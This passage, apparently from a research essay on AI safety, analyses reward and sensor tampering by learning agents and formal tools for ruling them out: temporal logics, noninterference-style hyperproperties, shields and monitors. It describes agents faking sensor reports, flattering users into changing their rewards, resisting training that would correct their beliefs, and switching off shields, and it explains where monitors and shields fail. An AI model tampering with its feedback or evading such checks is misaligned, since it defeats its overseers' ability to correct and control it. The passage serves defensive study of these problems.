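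Learning creates another difficulty because a changed model can represent the same belief differently. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, although nothing in the world had changed.

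As with changes to the reward function, the agent can either consider or ignore this inconsistency. Both of the following claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that it does not directly affect the state of the world:

- Claim 8 is that a considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. Since further training changes the model, such an agent could have a reason to resist training that would make its beliefs more accurate.
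- Claim 9 is that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future predictive models. This also requires that the agent plan as if its later actions will not use those models as information about the world.

Under Claim 9, the agent does not deliberately interfere with the relation between the world and its beliefs, so it is possible in principle to learn how to interpret those beliefs. The claim does not rule out interference with the agent's sensors.

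Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose a related design, in which the agent treats its reward signal as evidence about a utility function it has to learn. They remove the incentive to tamper by restricting the agent's actions. The restriction is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs, so designers do not need to list the actions that count as tampering, as they would for a formula such as "never fake".

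### Scoring the whole history

A reward function can also use the full record of the agent's actions and observations. Claim 7 is that some history-based reward function avoids the input tampering problem if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In the proof, the reward function gives reward only if the agent has followed that policy so far.

In the three-action game, such a function could give a reward of 1 per step for as long as the run matches (diamond, wait, wait). Honest play earns 3 and (diamond, fake, fake) earns 1, so the agent strictly prefers not to fake. This result is stronger than what belief-based rewards give. But the function also penalizes (diamond, diamond, wait), which is just as good for the designers as honest play.

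To write this reward function, the designers must already know how to do the task, in which case they could program the policy directly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that designers instead need a reward function that recognizes success, so that the agent can search for efficient ways to achieve it, but Claim 7 does not show how to find such a function.

A less rigid function for the game would subtract the number of "fake" actions from the number of reported diamonds. Both (diamond, wait, wait) and (diamond, fake, fake) would then earn 3, as they do with belief-based rewards. However, the designers would need to know which actions falsify the report and by how much, whereas with belief-based rewards the agent works this out itself.

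In principle, history-based rewards can do everything that belief-based rewards can, because a belief state only summarizes the history. Everitt and colleagues leave open which type is easier to design or train. Both designs also depend on an accurate record of actions. If an agent could get a fake recorded as "wait", the function that subtracts fakes would again give a reward of 6.

### Formulas that apply to false reports

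Whether a run satisfies a temporal formula also depends on the run's history, but only through the labels. If the labelling function records the agent's actions, G ¬fake forbids every plan that contains a fake. Often there is no such record. A robot's log may show that its arm moved, for example, but not that the arm put a picture in front of a camera.

Suppose a monitor receives only the sensor's reports. After one action, it cannot tell "diamond" from "fake", because both produce a report of one diamond. If the agent then waits, the two runs remain identical to the monitor:

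| Plan | Reports, from the start | Observed total | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond, wait, wait | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| fake, wait, wait | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

Any formula has the same truth value on two identical traces, so no formula over these labels can allow the first plan and forbid the second. Graded logic does not help either, because the monitors that Adalat and Belardinelli build from formulas take the labelling function as given. A false label therefore leads to a false score.

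A formula can still rule out falsified inputs that contradict known facts about the game. The game has only one diamond, so "always, at most one reported diamond" rules out (diamond, fake, fake). But an agent that has to satisfy this formula can fake one diamond and leave the real one outside.

To close the gap, the designer needs labels from a source that the agent cannot falsify. For example, a scale under the goal area could provide the label "delivered". The rule

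G (reported → delivered)

then forbids the plan (fake, wait, wait), because the sensor reports a diamond that the scale does not register. This works only if the agent cannot tamper with the scale. If it can, a second sensor gives little protection, because the agent can falsify the scale without losing any of its own view.

A source like this may be hard to find outside a simulation. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world built on the assumption that an agent can influence every channel through which it receives feedback. In one version, the distance between two blocks stores the current reward, and the agent can push the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the stored value temporarily, while moving the other corrupts it permanently. *REALab* evaluates the agent by a separate score that the agent can neither observe nor influence. This is possible because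 the simulator has access to the true state, and the paper notes that such a score may be efficiently computable only in simulation.

The blocks in *REALab* hold the reward, so pushing them interferes with the reward function's output, not its input. But the mathematical model behind *REALab* covers both. It includes a corruption function, which determines how the feedback the agent observes differs from the true feedback. This function depends on the state of the world, so the errors can depend on what the agent has done.

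### Noisy labels

Several recent papers allow for incorrect labels, but they mostly treat the errors as noise. In a causal influence diagram, fixed error rates correspond to leaving out the arrow that makes input tampering possible, which runs from the agent's actions to θᴼ.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies agents that have to guess which labels hold. In one game, a robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite and gives one cell a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, which is 51% after two. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so further digging should leave the belief at 30%. Agents that updated their beliefs this way dug repeatedly in the same cell.

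In a driving game, the agent's camera faces forward, so the agent cannot see the traffic light when it reverses into a junction. Agents that treated their best guess about each label as certain often reversed through red lights. They had found a situation in which the label was likely to be wrong, without changing the camera. A noise model can represent this if the error rate depends on the state.

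The best method in the study estimates the agent's progress from its whole history, and it did about as well as an agent with the true labels. Since the history includes actions, the method could in principle learn that a report after "fake" means nothing, but it would need examples of faking with the correct labels. The researchers collected their initial training data with a random policy, which would rarely discover an elaborate way to falsify a sensor. They also assume that the agent receives true rewards during training, an assumption that fails if the agent can falsify its reward inputs.

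*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the task's structure from noisy labels. In the main experiments, each label comes from a sensor with a known, fixed error rate. The method solved three office-delivery tasks with sensors that were right 90% of the time. With 80% accuracy, performance fell on the hardest task and dropped drastically when the agent had to visit five places in order.

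Like one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, this one can count repetition as new evidence. In an example from the paper, one signal from a coffee sensor gives the agent a 65% belief that it has reached the coffee machine. If the agent stays where it is for two more steps, the belief rises to 96% without any new information. Parac and colleagues found that this had little effect in their experiments, but they assume that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a human supervisor decides. Noise in the labels therefore cannot corrupt the reward for completing the task.

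A fixed error rate poorly describes a sensor that the agent controls. Suppose a monitor in the three-action game starts with a 50% probability that the diamond is in the goal, and treats the sensor as right 99% of the time. A single report that the diamond is there raises the probability to 99%. If the report came from "fake", the monitor now assigns 99% probability to something false, and treating later reports as independent evidence would raise that probability further.

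The same limitation affects shields, which block or replace actions that could lead to a violation. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that works without access to the true state or a precise model of how the agent perceives it. In a case study, unsafe states were less likely with this shield than with shields that assume perfect perception. The shield relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how much uncertainty to allow for. The method's usual guarantees require new data to resemble the old, and an agent that starts to falsify its sensors can make the new data different.

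Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to estimate a range for each error rate. Their shield tracks a cautious set of beliefs that fit the observations so far. With high probability over the training data, every action the shield allows meets a stated lower bound on safety over a limited number of steps, provided that the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. In the three-action game, a range estimated from honest runs might put the rate of false reports between 0 and 2%. When the agent chooses "fake" with the diamond outside the goal, the rate is 100%, so the guarantee no longer applies. A designer who knew about "fake" could model it as a separate action with its own error rate, but would have to do this for every method of falsification the agent might find.

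## Which facts about tampering can no single run show?

A single run cannot show whether the agent's behaviour affected its reward function, or whether the agent had a reason to influence it. Both facts depend on what would have happened in other runs, so no LTL formula can express them. Extensions of temporal logic that compare runs can express the first and part of the second.

### Two systems that share a run

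Suppose an agent either flatters its user or waits, and the user may then update the reward function. In one system, the user updates it whatever the agent does. In another, the user updates it only if the agent flatters them. When the agent flatters, both systems produce the trace "flatter, update", but the agent has influenced the user only in the second system.

A trace property is a set of traces, so whether it contains this trace doesn't depend on which system produced the trace. More detailed labels would help only if one recorded why the user updated, and then the labelling function would already contain the causal judgement.

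Looking at all the runs of each system helps a little, because "eventually update" is true in every run of the first system and false in one run of the second. But requiring "eventually update" in every run is the wrong rule, because it also rejects a harmless system in which the user never updates.

| System | If the agent flatters | If the agent waits | Does the agent have influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
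| Scheduled update | update | update | no |
| Persuadable user | update | no update | yes |
| No updates | no update | no update | no |

No trace property holds for every system without influence but fails for the persuadable system. A system satisfies a trace property if the property contains all of the system's traces. A property that held for every system without influence would therefore contain both traces of the scheduled system and both traces of the system with no updates. Those four traces include every trace of the persuadable system, so that system would satisfy the property too.

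This argument is a new derivation, but *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) contains a closely related result. The paper studies how outsiders could find out which personal information Google uses to choose advertisements. It proves that interacting with such a system from outside is not enough to establish with certainty that an input influences the output. For any system that appears to respond to its inputs, there could be another that would have produced the same outputs whatever the inputs were.

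Tschantz and colleagues therefore turned to randomized experiments, which give probabilistic evidence. A tester could likewise make the agent flatter the user in a random half of many test runs and compare how often updates follow in each half. A consistent difference would be good evidence that flattery influences updates. They left detecting a lack of influence for future work.

### Properties of sets of runs

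A hyperproperty is a property of a whole set of traces. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service whose mean response time over all runs must be below one second. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. The paper's main example from computer security is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. To judge one run, an analyst has to know whether the system also has a run with the same low-clearance observations but without those commands.

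HyperLTL, a logic that Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, can express such rules. It adds "for all traces" (∀) and "there is a trace" (∃) to LTL, and marks each atomic statement with the trace it describes. Some older temporal logics also quantify over runs. But as Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) explain in *Verifying Hyperliveness*, once a formula in those logics moves on to a second run, it can no longer refer to the first. They write noninterference as

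∀π ∀π′. G (iπ = iπ′ for every input i except h) → G (oπ = oπ′),

where π and π′ are any two traces, h is a secret input and o is a public output. If two runs have the same inputs apart from the secret one, they must have the same output throughout. To check this, a program can place two copies of the system side by side and test an ordinary LTL formula on the pair.

### A noninterference rule for the reward function

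Noninterference can be applied to reward tampering by treating the agent's actions as the secret input and the reward function as the public output. The resulting rule and its connection to causal models below are new derivations, not published results.

Let B stand for the background conditions, meaning everything that can affect the run but that the agent cannot influence. This includes the initial state, the user's character and intentions at the start, and any chance events. Let θ stand for the settings of the implemented reward function. The rule is

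∀π ∀π′. G (Bπ = Bπ′) → G (θπ = θπ′).

The rule requires any two runs with the same background conditions to have the same reward function at every step. The scheduled system satisfies it, since the update arrives whether the agent flatters or waits. The persuadable system violates it, as comparing its two runs shows. The three-action game also violates it, because (diamond, wait, wait) and (diamond, flip, wait) start from the same conditions and end with different signs.

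The set of traces has to include actions that the agent could have taken but didn't. Suppose the designers train an agent until it always flatters, and then examine only the runs it produces. The scheduled system and the persuadable system each yield a single trace, "flatter, update". The persuadable system passes because there is no other run to compare with this one. Removing runs can never break a rule about all pairs of runs, so an environment that passes with every possible action also passes with any trained policy. But an environment that passes with a trained policy may fail when the other possible actions are included.

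If the background conditions unfold over time, as with a coin toss at every step, a more useful formula requires the reward functions to agree for as long as the background conditions have agreed. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula of this shape for a related security rule. Finite parts of two runs are then enough to show a violation, but both runs are still needed, which makes such rules harder to enforce than a rule like "never flip".

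### Background conditions and causal models

The background conditions correspond to the background variables of a structural causal influence model, which Everitt and colleagues also call exogenous variables. Their values and the agent's actions together determine everything else in the model. Let θ(d, ε) be the history of the reward function when the agent takes actions d and the background variables have values ε. If B records exactly the values ε, two runs with the same B and different actions are two versions of the same situation, and the rule becomes

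θ(d, ε) = θ(d′, ε) for all d, d′ and ε.

The proof that a missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive used the same equation, so an agent whose environment satisfies the rule has no such incentive on the reward function. The rule can hold even if the diagram has an arrow from flattery to the reward function, because this user may ignore flattery. Checking this requires knowing the functions or the runs they generate, whereas checking for a missing path requires only the arrows.

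Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive as requiring both that the agent can control the variable and that control is useful to it. Noninterference concerns only whether the agent can control the variable.

Tschantz and colleagues prove a similar correspondence for probabilities. They show that a system has interference exactly when the secret inputs causally affect the public outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. An effect here means a change in the probability distribution of the outputs, which is easier to test for but can miss some tampering. In the chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent's swap leaves its two reward functions equally likely, so comparing their probabilities reveals no influence. But if the result of the coin toss is held fixed as a background condition, the swap changes which function the agent gets.

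The equation is only as good as the record of the background conditions. Suppose the user decides by tossing a coin that nobody records. Two runs can then have the same recorded conditions and different reward functions, so the rule fails even though the agent has no influence. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, point out that simple noninterference fails in this way whenever unexplained variation reaches the protected output. The usual remedy is generalized noninterference, which here would be

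∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G (θπ″ = θπ) ∧ G (aπ″ = aπ′),

where a is the agent's action. For any two runs, there must be a third with the reward function of one and the actions of the other. The user with the coin passes, because an update may or may not follow either action.

But this formula depends only on which combinations of action and outcome are possible. If the user updates 99% of the time after flattery and 1% of the time otherwise, all four combinations can still occur, so the system passes despite the agent's very large influence. To catch this, the designers need either a full record of the background conditions or a logic that includes probabilities.

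### Why the user's commands should not be held fixed

An alternative rule would hold the user's commands fixed instead of the background conditions, requiring any two runs with the same commands to have the same reward function. This is appealing because commands are easy to log and seem to come from outside the system. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) similarly identifies a system's inputs with exogenous variables because outside factors determine them.

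The persuadable system satisfies this rule. The user sends an update in one run and nothing in the other, so the commands differ and the formula does not constrain the pair. The rule would still detect an agent that rewrites the settings directly, but it misses every change the agent causes by manipulating the user. The commands lie on the causal path from the agent's action to the reward function, so holding them fixed blocks the path the rule was meant to test.

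Tschantz and colleagues had the same problem with Google. Google might pass personal information to an advertiser, which then sends back different messages that change the advertisements. Google shows no interference if the advertiser's messages are held fixed. They therefore treat Google and its advertisers as one system, so that the messages between them become internal. Similarly, a rule against manipulation has to include the user in the system and hold fixed only the facts about the user that the agent cannot influence. This is much harder than logging commands, because the designers need to know how the user would have reacted to other behaviour.

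### Permitting questions

The strict rule also forbids harmless influence. Suppose the reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and the user will correct it if the agent asks what to collect. Under the same background conditions, the reward function changes in a run where the agent asks and stays the same in a run where it doesn't, so the system violates the rule.

Security researchers face a similar difficulty, because useful systems usually have to reveal something. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* notes that some interactions between users with high and low clearance may not be breaches at all. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a password checker, which has to reveal whether a password is correct. They add the permitted fact to the "if" part of the formula, so that it compares only runs in which the checker gives the same verdict. The same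 method works for questions:

∀π ∀π′. G (Bπ = Bπ′ ∧ (askedπ ↔ askedπ′)) → G (θπ = θπ′).

The symbol ↔ means that the two statements are either both true or both false. The reward function may now depend on whether and when the agent asks, but not on anything else the agent does.

How much the formula permits depends on the labels. In the earlier example of a child choosing a career, suppose "asked" means that the child has asked either parent. The system satisfies the formula if the parents are sure to agree, but violates it if they are sure to disagree, because the answer then depends on which parent the child asks. If asking the mother and asking the father had separate labels, and the runs had to share both, the formula would allow the child to choose which parent to ask.

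The agent could also exploit timing, for example by waiting to ask until the user is tired and will agree to anything. A label "answered", which stays true once the user has replied, can close this gap:

∀π ∀π′. G (Bπ = Bπ′) → G ((answeredπ ↔ answeredπ′) → θπ = θπ′).

At each step, the formula compares the runs in which the user has already answered, even if the agent asked at different times. If asking later would have led to a different reward function, the system violates the formula.

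Neither version requires the agent to ask, so the agent is still allowed to walk around the user. A rule about single runs can add that requirement, as does the earlier rule that the agent must not push a rock before visiting the user. A complete specification may therefore need both kinds of formula.

### From influence to incentives

A logic must do more than compare runs to express the instrumental control incentive. The definition covers every optimal policy, so the logic would have to quantify over policies and rank them. The definition also uses expected utilities, while HyperLTL can only compare whether statements are true. Its nested counterfactual can describe a situation that does not occur in any run.

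In the earlier example of the jolted switch, the nested counterfactual concerns what the agent would earn if it pushed in the diamond and the switch stayed put. No available action produces that outcome, so a formula that quantifies over the system's runs cannot refer to it directly.

In simple cases, one can combine two real runs to get the same number. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the reward settings, the settings do not affect the state, and the agent commits to its whole plan at the start. Let π be a run of an optimal policy and π′ a run of some alternative plan under the same background conditions. The utility in the nested counterfactual is then

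Σ R(Sₜ from π; θₜ from π′).

For the jolted switch, taking the objects from the run with the push and the switch setting from the run without it gives 5 for the diamond and 1 for the rock, or 6 in total. In the three-action game, taking the objects from (diamond, flip, rock) and the sign from (diamond, wait, wait) gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, as before. If the agent's later actions depended on the reward settings, combining the runs this way would no longer be valid, because those actions might have moved the objects differently. Even where it is valid, a logic still needs arithmetic and a way to identify the optimal policies.

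### Logics with probabilities and policies

Probabilistic hyperlogics can express some of these facts. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) introduce one called PHL in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*. PHL quantifies over policies as well as runs and compares the probabilities of events. In one example, they use it to check whether entering the opposite lane when a car is approaching makes an accident more likely. The formula is true if there are two policies that differ only in this manoeuvre and have different accident probabilities. If we replace the manoeuvre with flattery and the accident with an update, the same formula would detect influence over the user who updates 99% of the time after flattery and 1% of the time otherwise, but not over a user who tosses a fair coin either way.

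PHL can also single out optimal policies if the objective is a probability. To put the three-action game in this form, let the agent enter a lottery at the end, with a chance of winning of (total + 3)/7. Observed totals in the game range from −3 to 4, so this is always between 0 and 1. Honest play wins with probability 6/7, while the tampering plan always wins. The statement that every optimal policy may flip is then

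∀σ ∃σ′. P(win under σ′) > P(win under σ) or P(F flip under σ) > 0,

where σ and σ′ are policies. Every policy must either have a better rival or have some chance of flipping. Optimal policies have no better rival, so they must satisfy the second condition. This is true of the game, whose only optimal plan includes a flip.

The formula still describes what optimal agents do, but not why they do it. In the earlier game without a rock, where pushing in the diamond always bumps the switch, a version of the formula about sign changes would be true even though the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the sign. To express the incentive, the designer would have to build the nested counterfactual into the model, for instance by adding a second copy of the game in which the sign takes the values it would have under another plan.

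No algorithm can check every PHL formula. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, found the same for a similar logic, but checking becomes possible in principle if the policies use neither chance nor memory. In one of their examples, though, only a policy that uses both can reach a certain state with probability 0.5. The restriction does no harm in the three-action game as long as the state includes the number of steps taken, because the optimal plan is unique and needs neither chance nor memory.

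Strategy logics express what agents can bring about by quantifying over strategies, which are rules for choosing actions. They can express statements such as "the agent has a strategy that changes the reward function whatever the user does". *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) lists HyperATL*, which adds comparisons between runs to a logic of this kind. It could be used to check whether the agent can force the reward function to differ from the one in a reference run. This would show whether the agent has that power, but not whether using it would benefit the agent.

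Rational verification comes closer to capturing incentives by checking whether a temporal formula holds in the runs that result when several agents are in equilibrium. With a single agent, the equilibria are its optimal policies, so this approach can check whether every optimal run satisfies G ¬flip. A standard agent in the three-action game fails this check. A version with the user as a second player could include users who anticipate flattery and stop responding to it. Like the PHL formula, though, it would treat a harmless side effect of optimal play the same as deliberate tampering.

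### Logics for causes within a run

Work on temporal causality identifies which part of a completed run caused some effect. In *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that takes a system, a run and an effect described by a temporal property, and computes the cause as another temporal property. For the run "flatter, update", the flattery would be the cause of the update in the persuadable system, but it would not be a cause in the scheduled system. The method can distinguish the two systems on a run they share because it also uses a model of each system. According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), the automaton that represents the cause can grow roughly exponentially with the size of the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect.

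Flattery can be a cause of an update that would have happened without it. Suppose the agent has set up a script that sends the user a gift if flattery fails, and the gift would also have led to the update. A test that checks only whether the update would have happened without the flattery would not count the flattery as a cause. Coenen and colleagues use a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles such backups. It lets the analyst keep some facts as they were in the actual run, in this case that the script sent no gift. With no gift, the update would not have happened without the flattery, so the flattery counts as a cause even though the agent had a backup plan.

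*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) combines operators for time, counterfactuals and knowledge. Its example is a hiring system in which a rejected applicant should know what different application would have led to an offer. Two versions of the system have the same possible runs, but only one lets applicants see what the recruiter wanted. For tampering, a formula could state that the agent knows the user might not have updated without the flattery. Here, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every run that the agent's observations so far cannot rule out, so knowing doesn't require any particular thought inside the agent.

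This logic needs a rule for deciding which alternative run is closest to the actual one. To detect manipulation, the rule should keep the background conditions the same and let the user's commands change. If closeness also depended on keeping the commands similar, the closest run might be one in which the user happened to update anyway, and the manipulation would be missed for the same reason as before. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check any formula of their logic on a system with finitely many states. The logic doesn't represent utilities or optimal policies, so it can express that an agent knew the effect of its flattery but not that the agent would benefit from it.

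### Incentives and events

In the three-action game, an agent may flip or not flip, with or without an instrumental control incentive on the sign of the rock's reward, and the game has an example of every combination. The standard agent has this incentive because it maximizes observed reward. The other agent judges plans by its current reward function and ignores time-inconsistency, so it does not have the incentive.

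| Combination | Agent | Run | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive and event | A standard agent that has found the optimal plan | diamond, flip, rock | 4 |
| Incentive without event | A standard agent that has not discovered what "flip" does | diamond, wait, wait | 3 |
| Event without incentive | An ignoring agent that happens to flip, and then acts on the new sign | diamond, flip, rock | 4 |
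| Neither | An ignoring agent that happens to wait | diamond, wait, wait | 3 |

The same two runs appear under both agents, so G ¬flip cannot distinguish an agent with the incentive from one without it. The causal criterion does distinguish them, but its result for the standard agent is the same whether or not that agent has learned to flip.

All four cases violate the noninterference rule, because the sign would have been different if the agent had acted differently. Disconnecting the button would satisfy that rule and remove the standard agent's incentive. An agent could still press the disconnected button, which would violate G ¬flip but leave the reward function unchanged.

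## Can either kind of requirement be enforced while the agent runs?

A separate program can enforce a rule such as G ¬flip by checking each action before it takes effect. Rules that compare runs are much harder to enforce, because the other run has usually not happened. No such program can enforce the absence of an incentive to tamper, because that requirement concerns the agent's objective and environment, and no single action violates it.

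### Building a shield

A shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of a temporal formula. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one for any formula that is a safety property. They do this before the agent starts, in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a safety automaton, which enters an error state as soon as the run violates the formula.
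2. Describe the environment with an abstract model that lists which labels can follow which actions. The model can leave out probabilities and anything else that doesn't matter to the formula.
3. Combine the two into a game. The agent picks actions, the environment picks any outcome that the model allows, and the agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state.
4. Remove the losing states. The error states go first. Then remove every state where each of the agent's actions could lead to a removed state, and repeat until no more states drop out. The remaining states are called the winning region.

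During the run, the shield keeps track of the current state and allows only actions that are certain to stay in the winning region.

For G ¬flip in the three-action game, the removal stops after the error state because the agent can always avoid a violation by choosing "wait". The shield therefore blocks only "flip".

Repeated removal matters when an action causes a violation later. Suppose the game has an extra action, "arm", which starts a timer. The timer reverses the sign when the agent takes its second action after arming, and nothing can stop it. For the rule G ¬changed, the removal goes as follows:

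| Pass | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign reversed | It violates the rule |
| 2 | Timer with one action left | Every action leads to the reversal |
| 3 | Timer with two actions left | Every action leads to the state with one action left |
| 4 | None | At the start, the agent can wait and stay where it is |

The shield therefore blocks "arm" as well as "flip", although arming the timer does not itself change the sign. It would block "arm" even if the timer failed 99% of the time, because the game models chance as an opponent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that can also replace the model's probabilities with an adversary's choices to give a worst-case guarantee.

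One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second can flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way prevents every violation in environments that fit the model. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

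Both proofs depend on the abstract model. Suppose the designer doesn't know that "load" also reverses the sign, so "load" is harmless in the model. The shield allows "load" and the sign changes, which is impossible in the model. The construction counts this mismatch as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Every later state also counts as winning, so the shield allows every action from then on, including "flip".

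Some formulas have no shield. If the user will correct the sign whatever the agent does, the agent cannot avoid violating G ¬changed, so the removal step also removes the starting state. The designer then needs a weaker formula, such as the one that allows authorized changes.

### What a shield leaves unchanged

With "flip" blocked, the best remaining plans in the three-action game earn 3. The agent's objective is unchanged and still gives (diamond, flip, rock) a total of 4.

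A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Suppose the shield replaces "flip" with "wait", and the agent credits "flip" with the reward that follows. The agent learns that the two actions are worth the same, and may settle on the policy (diamond, flip, wait), which earns 3 under the shield. If the designers then removed the shield, this policy would reverse the sign. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the agent for each forbidden choice, but the final policy might still contain such choices. With or without this punishment, the shield has to stay on after training.

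Whether a shielded agent has an instrumental control incentive on the sign depends on what the diagram includes. If the diagram treats the shield as a fixed part of the environment, no action can reverse the sign, so the agent has no such incentive, just as if someone had disconnected the button. But a shield is a program, and the agent may be able to interfere with that program as it can with a reward function.

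Suppose another action, "unlock", switches the shield off. This creates a path from the agent's action through the shield and the sign to the reward. In a run of four actions, honest play earns 4, while (diamond, unlock, flip, rock) earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. Adding the shield therefore gives the agent a reason to switch it off.

### What a monitor can enforce

A shield can plan ahead because it has a model of the environment. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to judge each run in isolation, so it cannot enforce rules about information flow, such as noninterference. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, which rules out liveness properties such as "every update eventually takes effect".

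A monitor that enforces rules by halting the program also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. Halting the program does not stop the clock, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit is counted in the program's own steps, halting works because the count stops too. The rule that a correction must take effect within two steps is also unenforceable this way if the environment keeps moving while the agent is halted, because the two steps can pass without the correction being installed.

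*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can hold back a program's actions, release them later, and insert actions of their own. For example, such a monitor could hold back any change the agent makes to its reward function until a signed approval arrives. Meanwhile, the agent would see the response it would get if the change had gone through.

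Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Subject to some technical conditions, they can enforce any rule that an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules renewal properties. "Every update eventually takes effect" is a renewal property if only one update can be pending at a time, because the run so far satisfies the rule each time an update takes effect. If updates can overlap, there can be an infinite run in which each new update arrives before the previous one takes effect. Every update in this run takes effect, but one is always pending, so no finite beginning satisfies the rule once the first update has arrived. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example of a program that must eventually close every resource it opens.

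This limit comes partly from requiring the monitor to leave acceptable runs unchanged. Designers who care about corrections can drop that requirement and have the monitor install each update as soon as it arrives. This changes runs in which the agent would have installed the update later, but designers have little reason to preserve the agent's timing.

A monitor must let some actions happen before it can see their effects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then decide not to send the email. If an agent flatters its user by email, the monitor has to release the message before anyone can observe its effect on the user.

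### Shields for corrections that may come late

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that can enforce any LTL formula, including liveness properties. The shield requires a model of which states can follow which actions, but not of how likely they are. From this model, it computes which actions the agent must never take, which it must eventually stop taking, and which it must keep taking if it keeps getting the chance. The shield sets the probability of the first kind to zero. For the last kind, it raises the probability each time the agent passes up a chance.

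Suppose an agent installs a pending update with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise postpones it. For each missed chance, the shield adds 0.1 to the weight of installing, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It also drops any action whose probability is 0.1 or less. After 10 missed chances, the probability of installing is 1.01/2, about half. After 89, the probability of postponing is 0.99/9.9 = 0.1, so the shield drops that option and the agent has to install the update. If the shield added only 0.01 each time, this could take 890 missed chances.

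Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded run satisfies the formula if it starts in a state from which the formula can still be satisfied. This is certain if the shield was built to treat chance as an opponent, and otherwise holds with probability 1. An action that permanently blocked the update channel would make the formula impossible to satisfy, so the shield would never allow it.

They also prove that, if the formula can be satisfied from every state, a small enough adjustment keeps the agent's discounted reward as close as one likes to what it would have earned without the shield. This is useful for a robot that has to visit a charging station now and then, but it is a drawback for a correction, because the shield stays close to the old reward by letting the old behaviour continue for longer.

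### Shields for unknown environments

The shields described so far require a correct model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses samples to estimate a range for each probability that matters to the formula. The designers set a limit on the probability of a violation, and the shield treats this limit as a budget that the agent uses up by taking risks.

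Suppose the limit is 5%, and a quick way of pushing objects bumps the sign switch with a probability between 2% and 4%. The shield uses the worst case, 4%. After one quick push that misses the switch, the remaining budget is (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 1%. A second quick push would exceed this budget, but the agent may choose it with a probability of up to 26%, since 0.26 × 4% is about 1%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that meet the limit for the estimated probability ranges. In the real environment, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges. In their experiments, shields that relied on a single estimate of each probability could let the agent break the limit. Enforcing a rule against tampering this way requires data on what the relevant actions do, so someone has to try them first, preferably in a simulator.

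*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts without a model, learns one during training and regularly rebuilds the shield from it. Since blocking every unfamiliar action would prevent the agent from learning, the shield allows actions until there is evidence against them. Compared with training without a shield, the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour fell by about 77% in a car-racing game but only 20% in a game with two robots on a grid.

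Waga and colleagues' shield guarantees safety only when the learned model covers everything the real system can do. Until then, it mostly prevents the agent from repeating its mistakes or making similar ones. This is useful if each mistake does limited damage, as when a simulated car leaves the road, but an agent may need to replace its reward function only once.

### Enforcing rules that compare runs

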